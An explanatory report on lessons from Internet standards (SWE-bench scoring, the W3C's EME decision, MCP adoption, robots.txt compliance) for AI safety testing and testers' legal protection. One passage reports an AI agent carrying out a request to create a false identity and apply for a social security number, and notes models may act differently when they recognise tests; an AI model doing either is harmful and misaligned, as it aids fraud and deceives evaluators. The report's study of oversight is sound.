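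Each version also needs its own number, and anyone who reports a score should include it. Epoch AI, a research group, runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and changed its software in February 2026, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks could score from 79.3% to 82.6% on the smaller set, depending on which tasks are missing.

### Agreement and accuracy

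However, agreement between teams shows only that a test is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when repeated. It doesn't show that the test is valid, meaning that it measures the danger it is supposed to measure. For example, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same set-up to make the comparison fair, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Another team that copied the set-up should get similar scores, but about 30% of the tasks would still be broken.

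Unreliability limits a test's validity. If one team gets 12% and another gets 31% on the same model, at least one is wrong, and nobody knows which. A test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If that share is half and the rest comes from who ran the test, the test's correlation with actual danger is at most 0.71. Averaging many teams' scores would help, but a developer that may choose its tester will choose the one with the lowest scores.

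The reply is correct, but it shows only that agreement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Requiring agreement can also mislead a group, because the easiest way to get it is to test something simple. Three teams will almost always agree on a model's score in a multiple-choice quiz about hacking, but that score may be poor evidence of whether the model can break into a network. NAAIMES similarly warns that automatic grading favours whatever a machine can score easily. I would choose a realistic exercise on which teams differ by 5 points over a quiz on which they agree perfectly.

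Before approving a test, the group needs to check separately that it measures what it is meant to measure. One way is to run the test on systems whose danger the group already knows. If a model has broken into real networks but scores low on the hacking test, the test is clearly wrong. This is the closest a safety test comes to the visible failure of two programs that can't connect. The group can also pay outsiders to build an unsafe system that passes the test, then publish how they did it.

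The editors can also compare scores with what models do in ordinary use, since models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In the network's third round, one agent carried out a request to create a false identity and apply for a social security number with it, while remarking that such simulations call for responsible use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI recommend using real conversations alongside written test questions, which can be narrow or easy to recognise as tests. If two models get the same score but one causes far more trouble in real conversations, the editors should revise the test even if every team agreed on the scores.

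## Answer objections of principle, from the W3C's decision on DRM

Even a well-tested standard needs outsiders who are free to examine the products built on it, because a standards body can't check every later version. The W3C had to decide whether to make that freedom a condition of approving Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), its standard for copy-protected video. Some members objected to the standard on principle, so better wording could not have satisfied them.

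### What EME standardised

Digital rights management (DRM) is software that lets people play a film or song only under the seller's rules. A film service sends the film encrypted, and a program on the viewer's device decrypts it while hiding the key from the viewer. Anyone who could read and change that program could copy the film, so its makers keep the code secret. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass DRM, often even for a lawful purpose, and many other countries have similar laws.

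Web pages used to play protected video through plug-ins, add-on programs such as Adobe's Flash and Microsoft's Silverlight. EME instead gives pages a standard set of commands for working with a content decryption module, the closed program that holds the key. Google makes a module called Widevine, Microsoft makes one called PlayReady, and Apple has its own.

Suppose a viewer using Chrome presses play on an encrypted film. The browser finds a label in the video file that identifies the key, and alerts the page. The page requests Widevine and passes it the label. Widevine produces a licence request, which the page sends to the film service's server. The server checks that the viewer has paid, adds rules such as an expiry date, and forwards the request to Google's licence service. According to Google, this service issues a licence that is only for that device and that nobody can alter. The page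 hands the licence to Widevine, which decrypts the film.

| Part of the chain | Does EME specify it? |
|---|---|
| Commands between the page and the browser | Yes |
| Licence requests and licences | Only how the page passes them on, not what they contain |
| Decryption module | Only limits on its behaviour, such as a ban on making its own network connections |
| Licence server and its rules | No |

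A browser can comply with EME without any vendor's DRM module. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a draft of the second version, requires only Clear Key, a simple system in which the page gives the browser the key openly. Studios would not trust Clear Key to protect a new film, so a browser that supports only Clear Key meets the standard but can't play Netflix.

### More than five years of argument

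Netflix, then a new W3C member, proposed EME with Google and Microsoft in February 2012, and the W3C decided in September 2013 that the work was in scope (W3C factsheet, 2016). Tim Berners-Lee, as the W3C's Director, had the final say. In *On Encrypted Video and the Open Web*, Berners-Lee (2013) argued that if video had to have some protection, it was better to discuss it openly and build it into browsers that could be open source. He admitted that the two sides were weighing very different things, such as a smooth user interface against "the danger that programmers will be jailed".

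The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined the W3C to fight EME and filed a formal objection, which obliges the W3C to answer in writing. When that failed, EFF offered in early 2016 to stop opposing EME if everyone in the working group signed a covenant modelled on the W3C's royalty-free patent rule. Under EFF's text, each participant would promise irrevocably not to sue anyone under anti-circumvention law, in any country, for bypassing an implementation of the standard, publishing a non-compliant one, or disclosing a flaw. Companies could still sue people who infringed their copyrights.

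The EFF backed its proposal with testimony that researchers had given the US Copyright Office. Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, said that on his lawyer's advice he had not studied several medical devices, including insulin pumps. He thought pumps were too unsafe to use without such research, so he injected himself many times a day.

The W3C had already accepted part of the argument. In November 2015 its Technical Architecture Group, which oversees the design of the Web, said W3C policy should make sure that broad testing and audit of the Web remained possible. But by the W3C's account, a large majority of members rejected both the EFF's version of the covenant and a slightly different one, after a task force had spent several months on the issue and exchanged hundreds of emails.

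According to Cory Doctorow (2016), the EFF's representative, the Director had considered making members sign a covenant, either before he renewed the group's charter or as a condition of final approval. Instead he let the work continue without one. When Doctorow asked the group to discuss a covenant before it finished, its chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, replied that the charter didn't cover the subject.

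Another member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, later proposed a much narrower promise, which would have protected only researchers who revealed leaks of data EME treats as private. Doctorow welcomed it. Mark Watson of Netflix replied that the Russian company Yandex had suggested something similar more than a year earlier and drawn "little interest". The EFF says the W3C's chief executive then effectively killed the proposal.

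Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, approved EME on 6 July 2017. The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) sorts the objections under seven headings and answers each. Berners-Lee had the editors gather the limits on modules into one section because readers had found them hard to follow. He judged that the standard already addressed concerns about free software and new browsers. He agreed that archivists needed unencrypted copies of films, but ruled this out of scope because the problem lay in DRM and copyright law. He overruled the demand for a covenant because members had strongly supported starting the work without one, and he held that a minority shouldn't now block a group that had done what its charter asked.

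The EFF gathered support from the 5% of members needed for an appeal, the first against a Director's decision in W3C history. Members voted until mid-September, and 185 took part. ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection* reports that 58.4% supported the decision (108 members), 30.8% opposed it (57) and 10.8% abstained (20). Excluding abstentions, 65.5% supported it, which was enough at the W3C but would not be enough to pass a draft ISO standard. Only about 23% of the W3C's 475 members at the time voted for EME.

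The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day. In its letter, the EFF accused the W3C of letting a core of supporters impose their will on "a sizeable group of objectors". In its appeal, the EFF (2017) had complained that the W3C never put the covenant to its members, and had asked for a poll of them on whether to negotiate one before approval. The members voted only on the Director's decision, so those who wanted both EME and a covenant could not vote for both.

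The two sides still disagree about whether members ever voted on the covenant. The W3C wrote in 2016 that members had voted on a different version from the one the EFF published. But Harry Halpin says in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (2017) that the W3C never held a formal vote on it. Halpin worked for the W3C and resigned over EME, so he isn't neutral. Both accounts could be true if the 2016 vote was an informal poll. Outsiders can't check, because the W3C keeps members' votes confidential. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* quotes Doctorow saying that the W3C censured the EFF for revealing even the approximate proportions of a vote.

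### The case on each side

Berners-Lee set out the supporters' case in February 2017, in the W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. The W3C, he wrote, "does not have any power to forbid anything." If it refused to recommend EME, browser makers would develop it elsewhere, and studios could move their films to apps or their own set-top boxes. He argued that a viewer who is going to watch the film anyway is safer in a browser. A phone app can record what its user watches, and it can learn a lot more if the user gives it access to a calendar. A browser can run the decryption module in a sandbox, which limits what the module can read and send.

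Jeff Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections on the EME debate* that critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility even though they did not get the covenant.

The opponents replied that these benefits depended on the covenant. A sandbox protects viewers only if it works, and researchers test it by attacking it, which might get them sued. Accessibility depended on the covenant too. EME allows warnings about flashing lights, which can trigger epileptic seizures, but Netflix has too many films for people to check by hand. Software could check them, but only by bypassing the encryption. The WHATWG, the browser makers' HTML group, published a post supporting the covenant. The Ethereum Foundation, whose developers do security research, also filed a formal objection (Pitts, 2017, *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*).

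Some companies argued that anti-circumvention law didn't apply to EME. The EFF answered that, in that case, they would give up nothing by agreeing to the covenant. Whether a company would agree is a good test of its sincerity, although it could have another reason to refuse. Halpin suspects that the covenant would have overridden vendors' existing commitments to enforce the DMCA without the clear benefit that the patent rule gives them.

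The main disagreement was over how much leverage the W3C had. Berners-Lee thought it had little, partly because the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue. The EFF replied that a DRM maker can sue more easily than a studio, since a studio has to show that someone broke the lock on one of its own films. It also argued that so many companies held DRM patents that only the W3C, whose members license theirs freely, could produce a common interface. If so, the vendors needed the W3C. But Netflix began using EME in 2013, four years before the standard was final, so the vendors could manage without the W3C's approval for some time. The W3C probably had some leverage in 2013 and very little by 2016.

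### What happened afterwards

The supporters were right that EME would spread. All four major browsers supported it by 2016, before the W3C approved it, and Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, reports that every major browser still does in 2026. Streaming Media quoted an observer who called EME "a done deal" by the time of the approval. A refusal would therefore have done viewers little harm, which weakens the argument that the W3C had to approve EME to protect them. Some opponents also feared that DRM would spread from video to the text of web pages, but the EME draft of July 2026 still covers only audio and video.

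The opponents were right about small browsers. Samuel Maddock spent two years building Metastream, an open-source browser for watching videos in sync with friends. *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me* describes how Google made him wait four months and then, in 2019, refused him a Widevine licence. Maddock says this was because Google won't allow DRM in an open-source project. His later post, *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, reports that Brave, a better-known newcomer, had also faced delays.

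The W3C had treated this objection as settled because recent new browsers had been able to support EME with one of the popular modules. Under the old system, though, a new browser only had to support the plug-in interface, and its users could install Flash themselves. EME let module vendors decide which browsers could play protected films, and the three main vendors, Google, Microsoft and Apple, all make competing browsers.

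The record on security is mixed. In June 2016 researchers in Israel and Germany revealed a serious bug in Chrome's DRM, which the EFF used to argue for more scrutiny. The bug let people save films they were only supposed to stream, so it hurt studios more than viewers. Vendors can also replace a DRM module quickly. According to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, Google released a new Widevine module to all Chrome users from 28 October 2025 and deactivated every earlier version twelve weeks later, on 20 January 2026. By contrast, users of an old plug-in could keep running it for years. But outsiders can't freely inspect the new module, so they don't know how many flaws remain.

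There is little evidence of threats against researchers who study EME. In 2017 Halpin knew of no DRM lawsuit involving EME. In November 2020 Google sent a DMCA notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and GitHub removed a browser extension that decrypted Widevine video. The extension's author had presented it as proof that the protection was weak, but people could also use it to copy films. The covenant wouldn't have helped him, because it covered lawsuits, not takedown notices.

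The small number of public threats doesn't prove that the opponents worried too much, since a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice leaves no court record. American law has moved partway towards the covenant. In 2018 the Copyright Office widened its exemption for good-faith security research to cover software on most kinds of device. But the exemption lapses unless the Office renews it every three years, and it doesn't let researchers distribute tools for bypassing a lock. The EFF also challenged section 1201 itself in court, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in August 2024.

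On balance, Berners-Lee predicted the companies' behaviour correctly, but the W3C could have withheld its endorsement with little harm to viewers. Doing so probably wouldn't have won the covenant in 2016.

### From one Director to a council

Halpin described the W3C of 2017 as a parliamentary monarchy, with no way to replace the Director. In June 2023, the W3C moved decisions on formal objections from the Director to a council made up of the chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The W3C's member organisations elect most of the members of those two groups. The council can uphold an objection or overrule it, and it publishes its reasons. Council members can remove one of their number from a case over a conflict of interest.

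The old rules already required the Director to publish the substance of any dissent, and answer it, at least 14 days before a standard came out, according to Philippe Le Hégaret of the W3C. With a council, several people have to agree on the answer, so a company can't win by persuading one person, and no one has to take all the blame alone. Any formal objection to the second version of EME would go to the council.

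It is hard to say whether a council would have decided differently in 2017. The Technical Architecture Group had backed outside testing, but that doesn't mean its members would have delayed a standard that browsers already used. A council also can't make companies sign a promise. It can only refuse approval, and by 2017 that threat was weak.

### What protects AI testers now

Many AI safety standards will have the same structure as EME. A standard might specify how an outside tester sends questions to a model, or how a monitoring program reports misbehaviour to a regulator, while the model and the monitor stay closed. Being closed is a bigger problem for a safety monitor than for EME's module. People could still watch films through EME if nobody examined the module, but if nobody can examine the monitor, the public gets little from the standard except the reassurance of the standards body's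 name.

An AI developer usually runs its model on its own servers, so it can stop a tester without suing, by closing their account. Many developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which safety testers often have to try to do. Around the start of 2024, Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model reproduced frames from well-known films. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

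American law offers these testers limited help. The Justice Department told prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, though, and it isn't clear that a search for biased or dangerous answers counts as security research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request for an exemption from section 1201 for research into the trustworthiness of AI models. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over access to their services, not from section 1201. A covenant copied from the EFF's would therefore not help most AI testers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report serious dangers, but not outsiders who find them.

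The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Companies that signed its safety and security chapter promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use what they find as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

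But the company decides which applicants qualify as evaluators, so the promise may not cover someone who finds a danger without applying. The code is also a commitment to the European Commission, so a researcher probably could not rely on it in court.

### The bargain, and when to ask for it

A standards body can start from the European terms and add what they lack. Before it approves an interface around a closed model or monitor, it should have every participating developer promise not to sue, threaten, ban or send takedown notices to anyone who follows the testing rules, including people the developer did not choose. The promise should be irrevocable and bind any company that later buys the developer, like a patent promise at the IETF.

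Developers have good reason to want limits, because a person who extracts instructions for a weapon can call it research. The rules should require testers to report such findings privately, and only a vetted group should receive models without safeguards. Halpin suggested that a neutral third party judge whether each company's disclosure policy protects researchers well enough. An AI standards body could have a similar panel decide whether a tester acted in good faith, since neither the company nor the tester should judge that alone.

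Each developer also has to provide access, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a tester who can't reach the system. To test a monitoring interface, testers would need to deliberately make a model misbehave and see whether the monitor reports it. The charter should specify how many testers get that access and who pays for the computing.

The body should ask for all this in the charter. Suppose approval is worth 5 to a developer at that stage, because customers look for the body's name, and the right to shut out testers is worth 2. The developer will give up that right to get approval. Once its product works with its rivals' products and customers have accepted them, approval may be worth only 1, and the developer will refuse. The W3C tried to negotiate after browsers had adopted EME, and the Director cited the lack of a covenant in the original charter as a reason to go ahead without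 one.

The critics' timing was also bad. The EFF opposed the work outright when the W3C accepted it in 2013, and did not offer the covenant until more than two years later. People who object to an AI standard on principle can keep arguing against the whole project, but they should have a condition ready for the charter vote in case they lose that argument.

Members should vote on that condition separately from the standard, and the body should publish the totals. At the W3C, this would have settled the argument about what members wanted and let supporters of EME who also wanted the covenant vote for both.

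If the developers still refuse, the body can publish the interface as an ordinary technical format, since a common format may be useful, but without the word "safety" or the body's certification mark. The developers may take the work to another body, as the browser makers did with HTML. That would be a smaller loss than approving a safety standard whose claims nobody outside the companies could check.

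## Get developers to implement it

After a body approves a standard, developers still have to implement it. In a 2008 study published by the RFC Editor, Thaler and Aboba looked for what successful protocols had in common. They compared eight cases, including the early Web, remote login and a mobile-phone protocol with a $27,000 entrance fee, and concluded that two features mattered most at the start.

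The benefits of a protocol have to outweigh the burdens for whoever installs it. Those burdens include new hardware, disruption to existing operations, retraining and changes to how a company earns money. The protocol also has to be useful to early adopters while most of the Internet doesn't support it, and it spreads more easily if one team can install it without asking anyone else. When rival protocols were equal in both respects, the one with free code and a freely available specification usually won.

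Good design and security made little difference to a protocol's early adoption, but they helped it last. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi networks, had serious flaws but spread anyway because there was no alternative and each network's owner could turn it on without coordinating with others. An AI safety test could spread in the same way without making anyone safer.

The study gives drafters four questions to ask:

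- Does the standard solve a problem that the adopter already has?
- Does the first adopter gain before anyone else follows?
- Can one team put it in place?
- Is there free code?

Thaler and Aboba chose their own cases and judged each one themselves, so their study is closer to informed opinion than to measurement. Events since 2008 provide a better test of their conclusions.

### HTTPS, IPv6 and forged addresses

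HTTPS is the encrypted form of the Web's main protocol. Netscape introduced it in 1994, but twenty years later most page loads were still unencrypted. To use it, a website needed a certificate, a file in which a recognised organisation confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) reports that getting one was mostly complicated manual work and often expensive, and that many people saw no need for HTTPS.

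Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate service that opened in 2015, removed the expense and most of the work. A free program on the site's server requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, the program posts it at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the requester controls the site. Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate, and the program renews it automatically.

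Browser makers meanwhile put pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome introduced its "Not Secure" warning for unencrypted sites in 2018 and began using HTTPS by default in the address bar in 2021. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

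Willison's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt* reports that the share of Firefox traffic using HTTPS rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80%. The Internet Security Research Group, which runs Let's Encrypt, says the worldwide share started below 30% and the rise took about five years. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives higher figures. It reports that about 90% of all websites use HTTPS, as do 98.86% of requests from people on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

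IPv6 spread far more slowly. The IETF issued a revised specification in December 1998, but the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%, according to Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026). ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026) cites lower figures of 43.13% from APNIC and 40.1% from Cloudflare. The engineer Randy Bush pointed out that IPv6 was only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to each other, and attributed Google's figure to "us humans looking at youtube" (*More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, 2026).

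Early adopters of IPv6 gained little, because they still had to run the old protocol, IPv4, to reach everyone else. Network address translation (NAT) also eased the address shortage that IPv6 was meant to solve, by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. Any household or company could install NAT on its own and benefit the same day.

The third case is a security practice that the IETF recommended in May 2000, in a document engineers call BCP 38: networks should drop outgoing packets whose source address isn't theirs. This guards against an attack in which someone sends small requests to thousands of servers with the victim's address forged as the sender. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, which can knock it offline. A network that filters its packets this way mostly protects other networks.

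In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found consistent outbound filtering in 11.0% of the 2,648 IPv4 networks for which they had results. That figure is probably too low, since one of their methods can detect only networks that don't filter. For IPv6, they relied on volunteers running a test program and found consistent outbound filtering in 80.5% of 481 networks.

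| | HTTPS | IPv6 | Filtering forged addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1994 | Revised specification, 1998 | 2000 |
| Adoption in 2026 | About 90% of websites | 40% to 50% of users | 11.0% of tested IPv4 networks |
| Solves the adopter's own problem? | For shops and banks; for others once browsers warned visitors | Only if it is short of addresses | Rarely |
| First adopter gains? | Yes, browsers already supported it | Little | Hardly |
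| One team can do it? | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| Free code? | Yes, and free certificates from 2015 | Yes | Often built into routers |

### What the differences prove

The table fits Thaler and Aboba's conclusions, but the adoption figures count different things (websites, users and networks), so they can only be compared roughly. Filtering also shows that free code and easy installation aren't enough when the benefit goes to someone else, as it does with most AI safety tests.

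HTTPS provides the best evidence that the price and effort of adopting a standard matter, because both fell while the protocol stayed much the same. But other things changed in the same years. Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and browsers offered a faster version of the Web's protocol only over encrypted connections. Nobody can say how much of the growth in HTTPS came from free certificates and how much from warnings.

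The fact that the benefits go to other networks doesn't fully explain why many networks don't filter, either. A network can also protect itself by dropping incoming packets whose source addresses are forged to look internal. Wang and colleagues found at least some inbound filtering in about a third of IPv4 networks, compared with a seventh for outbound filtering. That difference fits the incentives, but about two thirds of networks still did no inbound filtering, even though it would protect them. Some operators may not know about the problem, or may fear dropping legitimate traffic.

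Voluntary promises seem to help a little. Network operators who join a scheme called MANRS commit to good routing practices, and the scheme recommends filtering. In the IETF copy of the draft by Wang and colleagues, 37.5% of tested members consistently filtered outbound traffic, compared with 10.1% of other networks. But careful operators are probably more likely to join, and more than half of the tested members still didn't filter.

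Publicity has been slow to work. CAIDA, a research group that tests for forged packets, lists the networks that let them out. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) includes a network first caught in September 2016, and its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) records that the network fixed the problem on 12 March 2026, nine and a half years later. The testing project's funding has lapsed and it relies on donations, according to CAIDA's *Spoofer* page.

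### Why rivals adopted the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a format that lets AI applications find and use outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic released it in November 2024. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google did a month later. By December 2025, its maintainers counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications. Downloads had passed 400 million a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so download counts are a better measure of growth than of the number of users.

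MCP does well on all four questions. Every AI company wanted its models to use tools, and each had been building its own connections. If 5 AI applications each need to connect to 100 services, developers have to write 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, they write 5 clients and 100 servers. A developer could write a server for an existing service without asking its owner or any AI company, run it on one computer, and use it the same day. The software development kits were free. A rival that adopted MCP gained access to every server already written for Anthropic's models. It also gave up very little, since AI companies don't compete mainly on how their models connect to tools.

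Security came later. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the changes:

- The first version had no mandatory login for servers on the Internet.
- In March 2025 the maintainers chose OAuth 2.1, a way for users to give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password.
- In June 2025 they required servers to check that an access token had been issued for them and not for another server.
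- In November 2025 they changed how servers identify the applications that connect to them.

The July 2026 version tightened these rules again. But as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) notes, the protocol doesn't enforce them, and a server can run without a login.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. They wrote at the time, "For MCP little changes." Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for a top-tier membership, according to The Stack.

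The move gave MCP a legal home outside Anthropic, which should reassure companies that worry about depending on a competitor. It can't explain why Anthropic's largest rivals adopted MCP, because they had already done so. Thaler and Aboba similarly found that several successful protocols, including the Web's, opened up their maintenance only after they had spread.

### Can safety rules ride on a popular protocol?

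Tying a safety test to a protocol that vendors already want was effective in the payoff games, but MCP's record in 2026 is mixed.

Logins are the best evidence in favour. About 59% of the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found required some form of login. Hosting companies can raise that figure. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tested 76 reachable servers, 56 of them on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of every server. Of those 56, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect. Only 10 of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere required one. The sample is small, and careful developers may have chosen Smithery, but the platform's design is a simple explanation for most of the difference.

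The other 41% of servers in the larger study had no login. Most of those Zhou and colleagues looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one company's server exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names and phone numbers. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They could test only these 119 from outside, so the sample may not be typical.

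MCP also has labels that describe what a tool does, such as whether it only reads data or can delete it. Applications can use them to decide when to ask the user for permission. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI does this. Unlabelled tools count as potentially destructive, which is a sensible default, but the labels are optional and many servers don't have them. MCP's maintainers wrote in March 2026 that applications vary in how strictly they follow the default, and that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use technical barriers instead. Business customers want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents see the permission requests as friction. Proposals for richer labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI staff, were still drafts that spring.

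Logins did better than labels because they protect the server's owner, who therefore wants to enforce them. They also meet the conditions that the tie in the games needed, because software can check the pass and automatically refuse anyone without one. An application that relies on a label has to trust whoever wrote it. A safety test could work like a login if, for example, a bank's server accepted connections only from models with a current, signed result. The bank would have a reason to require this, but it would also need proof of which model was connecting, because an application could present one model's result while running another.

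Adding one safety rule can also weaken another. Of Sohail's 76 servers, 63 required logins that blocked outside scanners, so researchers couldn't check their tool descriptions for hidden instructions that would mislead a model. A protocol that requires logins should also give auditors a way to access the servers.

MCP spread partly because its first version required so little of developers, and a stricter version might have lost to a simpler rival. But by the time its drafters added the rules, thousands of servers were already running without them. The drafters of a new protocol could include the safety field from the start, leave it optional, and announce the date after which applications will refuse connections that lack it.

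### Levers that lower the cost of adopting, or raise the cost of refusing

Most of what makes a standard easy or hard to adopt is outside its designers' control, so they need help from companies that have their own reasons to provide it.

| Lever | Who has a reason to use it | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reference code | Small developers, makers of testing software | Large developers with their own tests |
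| Default settings | Hosts and application makers who would be blamed for a breach | Developers who want agents to run without interruption |
| Procurement terms | Governments, banks, hospitals | Staff who want the newest model at once |
| Insurance | Insurers, who pay for accidents | Developers that expect poor scores |
| Cloud providers | Providers worried about liability | Providers that sell their own models |
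| App stores and directories | Owners who would be blamed for a harmful listing | Developers left out, and owners whose own products fail |

The people writing a standard should start with reference code, which is free software that does what the standard requires, because they can write it without anyone's permission. In the safety-test game, free software that cut the cost of the test from 4 to below 3 would make testing the better choice even without a penalty. The code should come with a conformance suite, which checks whether other versions work correctly. The MCP project grades its software kits partly on conformance tests, and its blog, Model Context Protocol, reports that the Ruby kit reached the top tier with a 100% pass rate. Free code won't shorten the delay that a test adds to a launch, and that delay may matter more to a leading developer than the cost of the test.

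Default settings work because most people never change them, and one company can change a default for everyone who uses its product. Smithery did this for logins, and Google did it for HTTPS in Chrome. Similarly, an AI development platform could run the standard test on every model a customer uploads, unless the customer turns it off. The platform should report how many customers turn the test off.

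Buyers can write the test into their contracts, but they have to require its use and not just the purchase of a certificate. GOSIP made the mistake of requiring only the purchase. A hospital has good reason to insist on use, since it answers to patients when a model gives bad advice. One hospital has little influence over a large developer, so buyers should agree on the same clause, ideally one that a government already uses.

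Insurers could charge less for models that pass. To set the discount, they would need to know how much passing reduces accidents, and there are few AI claims to learn from, so they have a strong reason to support a common format for incident reports. Insurance will probably influence companies that use models more than the largest developers, who can afford to go without cover. Insurance is also poorly suited to catastrophes, because a loss big enough to bankrupt the insurer wouldn't be paid in full.

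A few cloud companies run the computers that most developers need. They could refuse to host untested models, but they earn money from hosting, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell models or invest in companies that make them. A joint refusal could also be treated as an illegal boycott under antitrust law. One provider could more safely offer the test free on its own machines and show the latest result for every model in its catalogue, including its own.

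App stores and directories can reject products. Anthropic's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and the company says millions of people use them every day. In April, Censys had found 12,520 MCP services on the Internet, so a rule for the directory would not apply to most servers, but it might cover much of their use. Anyone can connect an unlisted server, which limits the directory's power over developers but makes it easier for developers to accept strict rules.

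Whoever holds one of these levers should increase pressure on a published schedule. Chrome left eight years between its warning label in 2018 and the permission request planned for October 2026, which gave website owners time to switch to HTTPS. An AI model directory could move faster because it has far fewer developers to notify. It could mark models without a current test result for six months, then hide them from search, and remove them after a year.

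## Enforce the standard

The IETF and the W3C have no inspectors and can't fine or otherwise punish anyone, and for most of their work they don't need to. Nottingham calls their method regulation by architecture, borrowing a term from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. A protocol limits what a product can do, instead of punishing violations afterward as a law does. A browser that sends garbled requests can't load pages, so nobody has to check for violations.

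Standards for crawlers and safety tests don't enforce themselves, because a company can break the rule and still have a working product. Someone has to notice the breach and penalize the company by more than it gained. Some Internet standards have had nobody to do that, while others have had the backing of a law or of a company that could shut offenders out. Governments have begun to give regulators powers over AI developers.

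### Robots.txt has no enforcer

Robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers instructions, dates from 1994, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. That standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization".

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how many crawlers honour the request by changing robots.txt on a busy website at their institution. They posted four versions for two weeks each in early 2025. The first restricted almost nothing, to show how crawlers normally behaved. The second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third asked most of them to stay in one folder, and the last asked most of them to stay out entirely. Eight crawlers, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the two strictest versions. Under the total ban,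 a crawler was allowed to fetch only robots.txt, so they scored each one by the share of its requests that were for that file.

Average compliance fell as the rules got stricter, from 62% for the wait to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the ban. Compliance varied widely among the AI crawlers.

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | Obeyed "one folder only" | Obeyed "stay out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
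| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Crawlers whose operators had publicly promised to obey were more likely to comply. The study lists 18 such crawlers of all kinds. Under the total ban, 11 of them kept more than 90% of their requests within the rule, but six kept less than 5%. None of the five crawlers listed as making no promise kept more than 38% within it. Kim and colleagues also cite a smaller test in which all six AI crawlers that had promised to obey did so.

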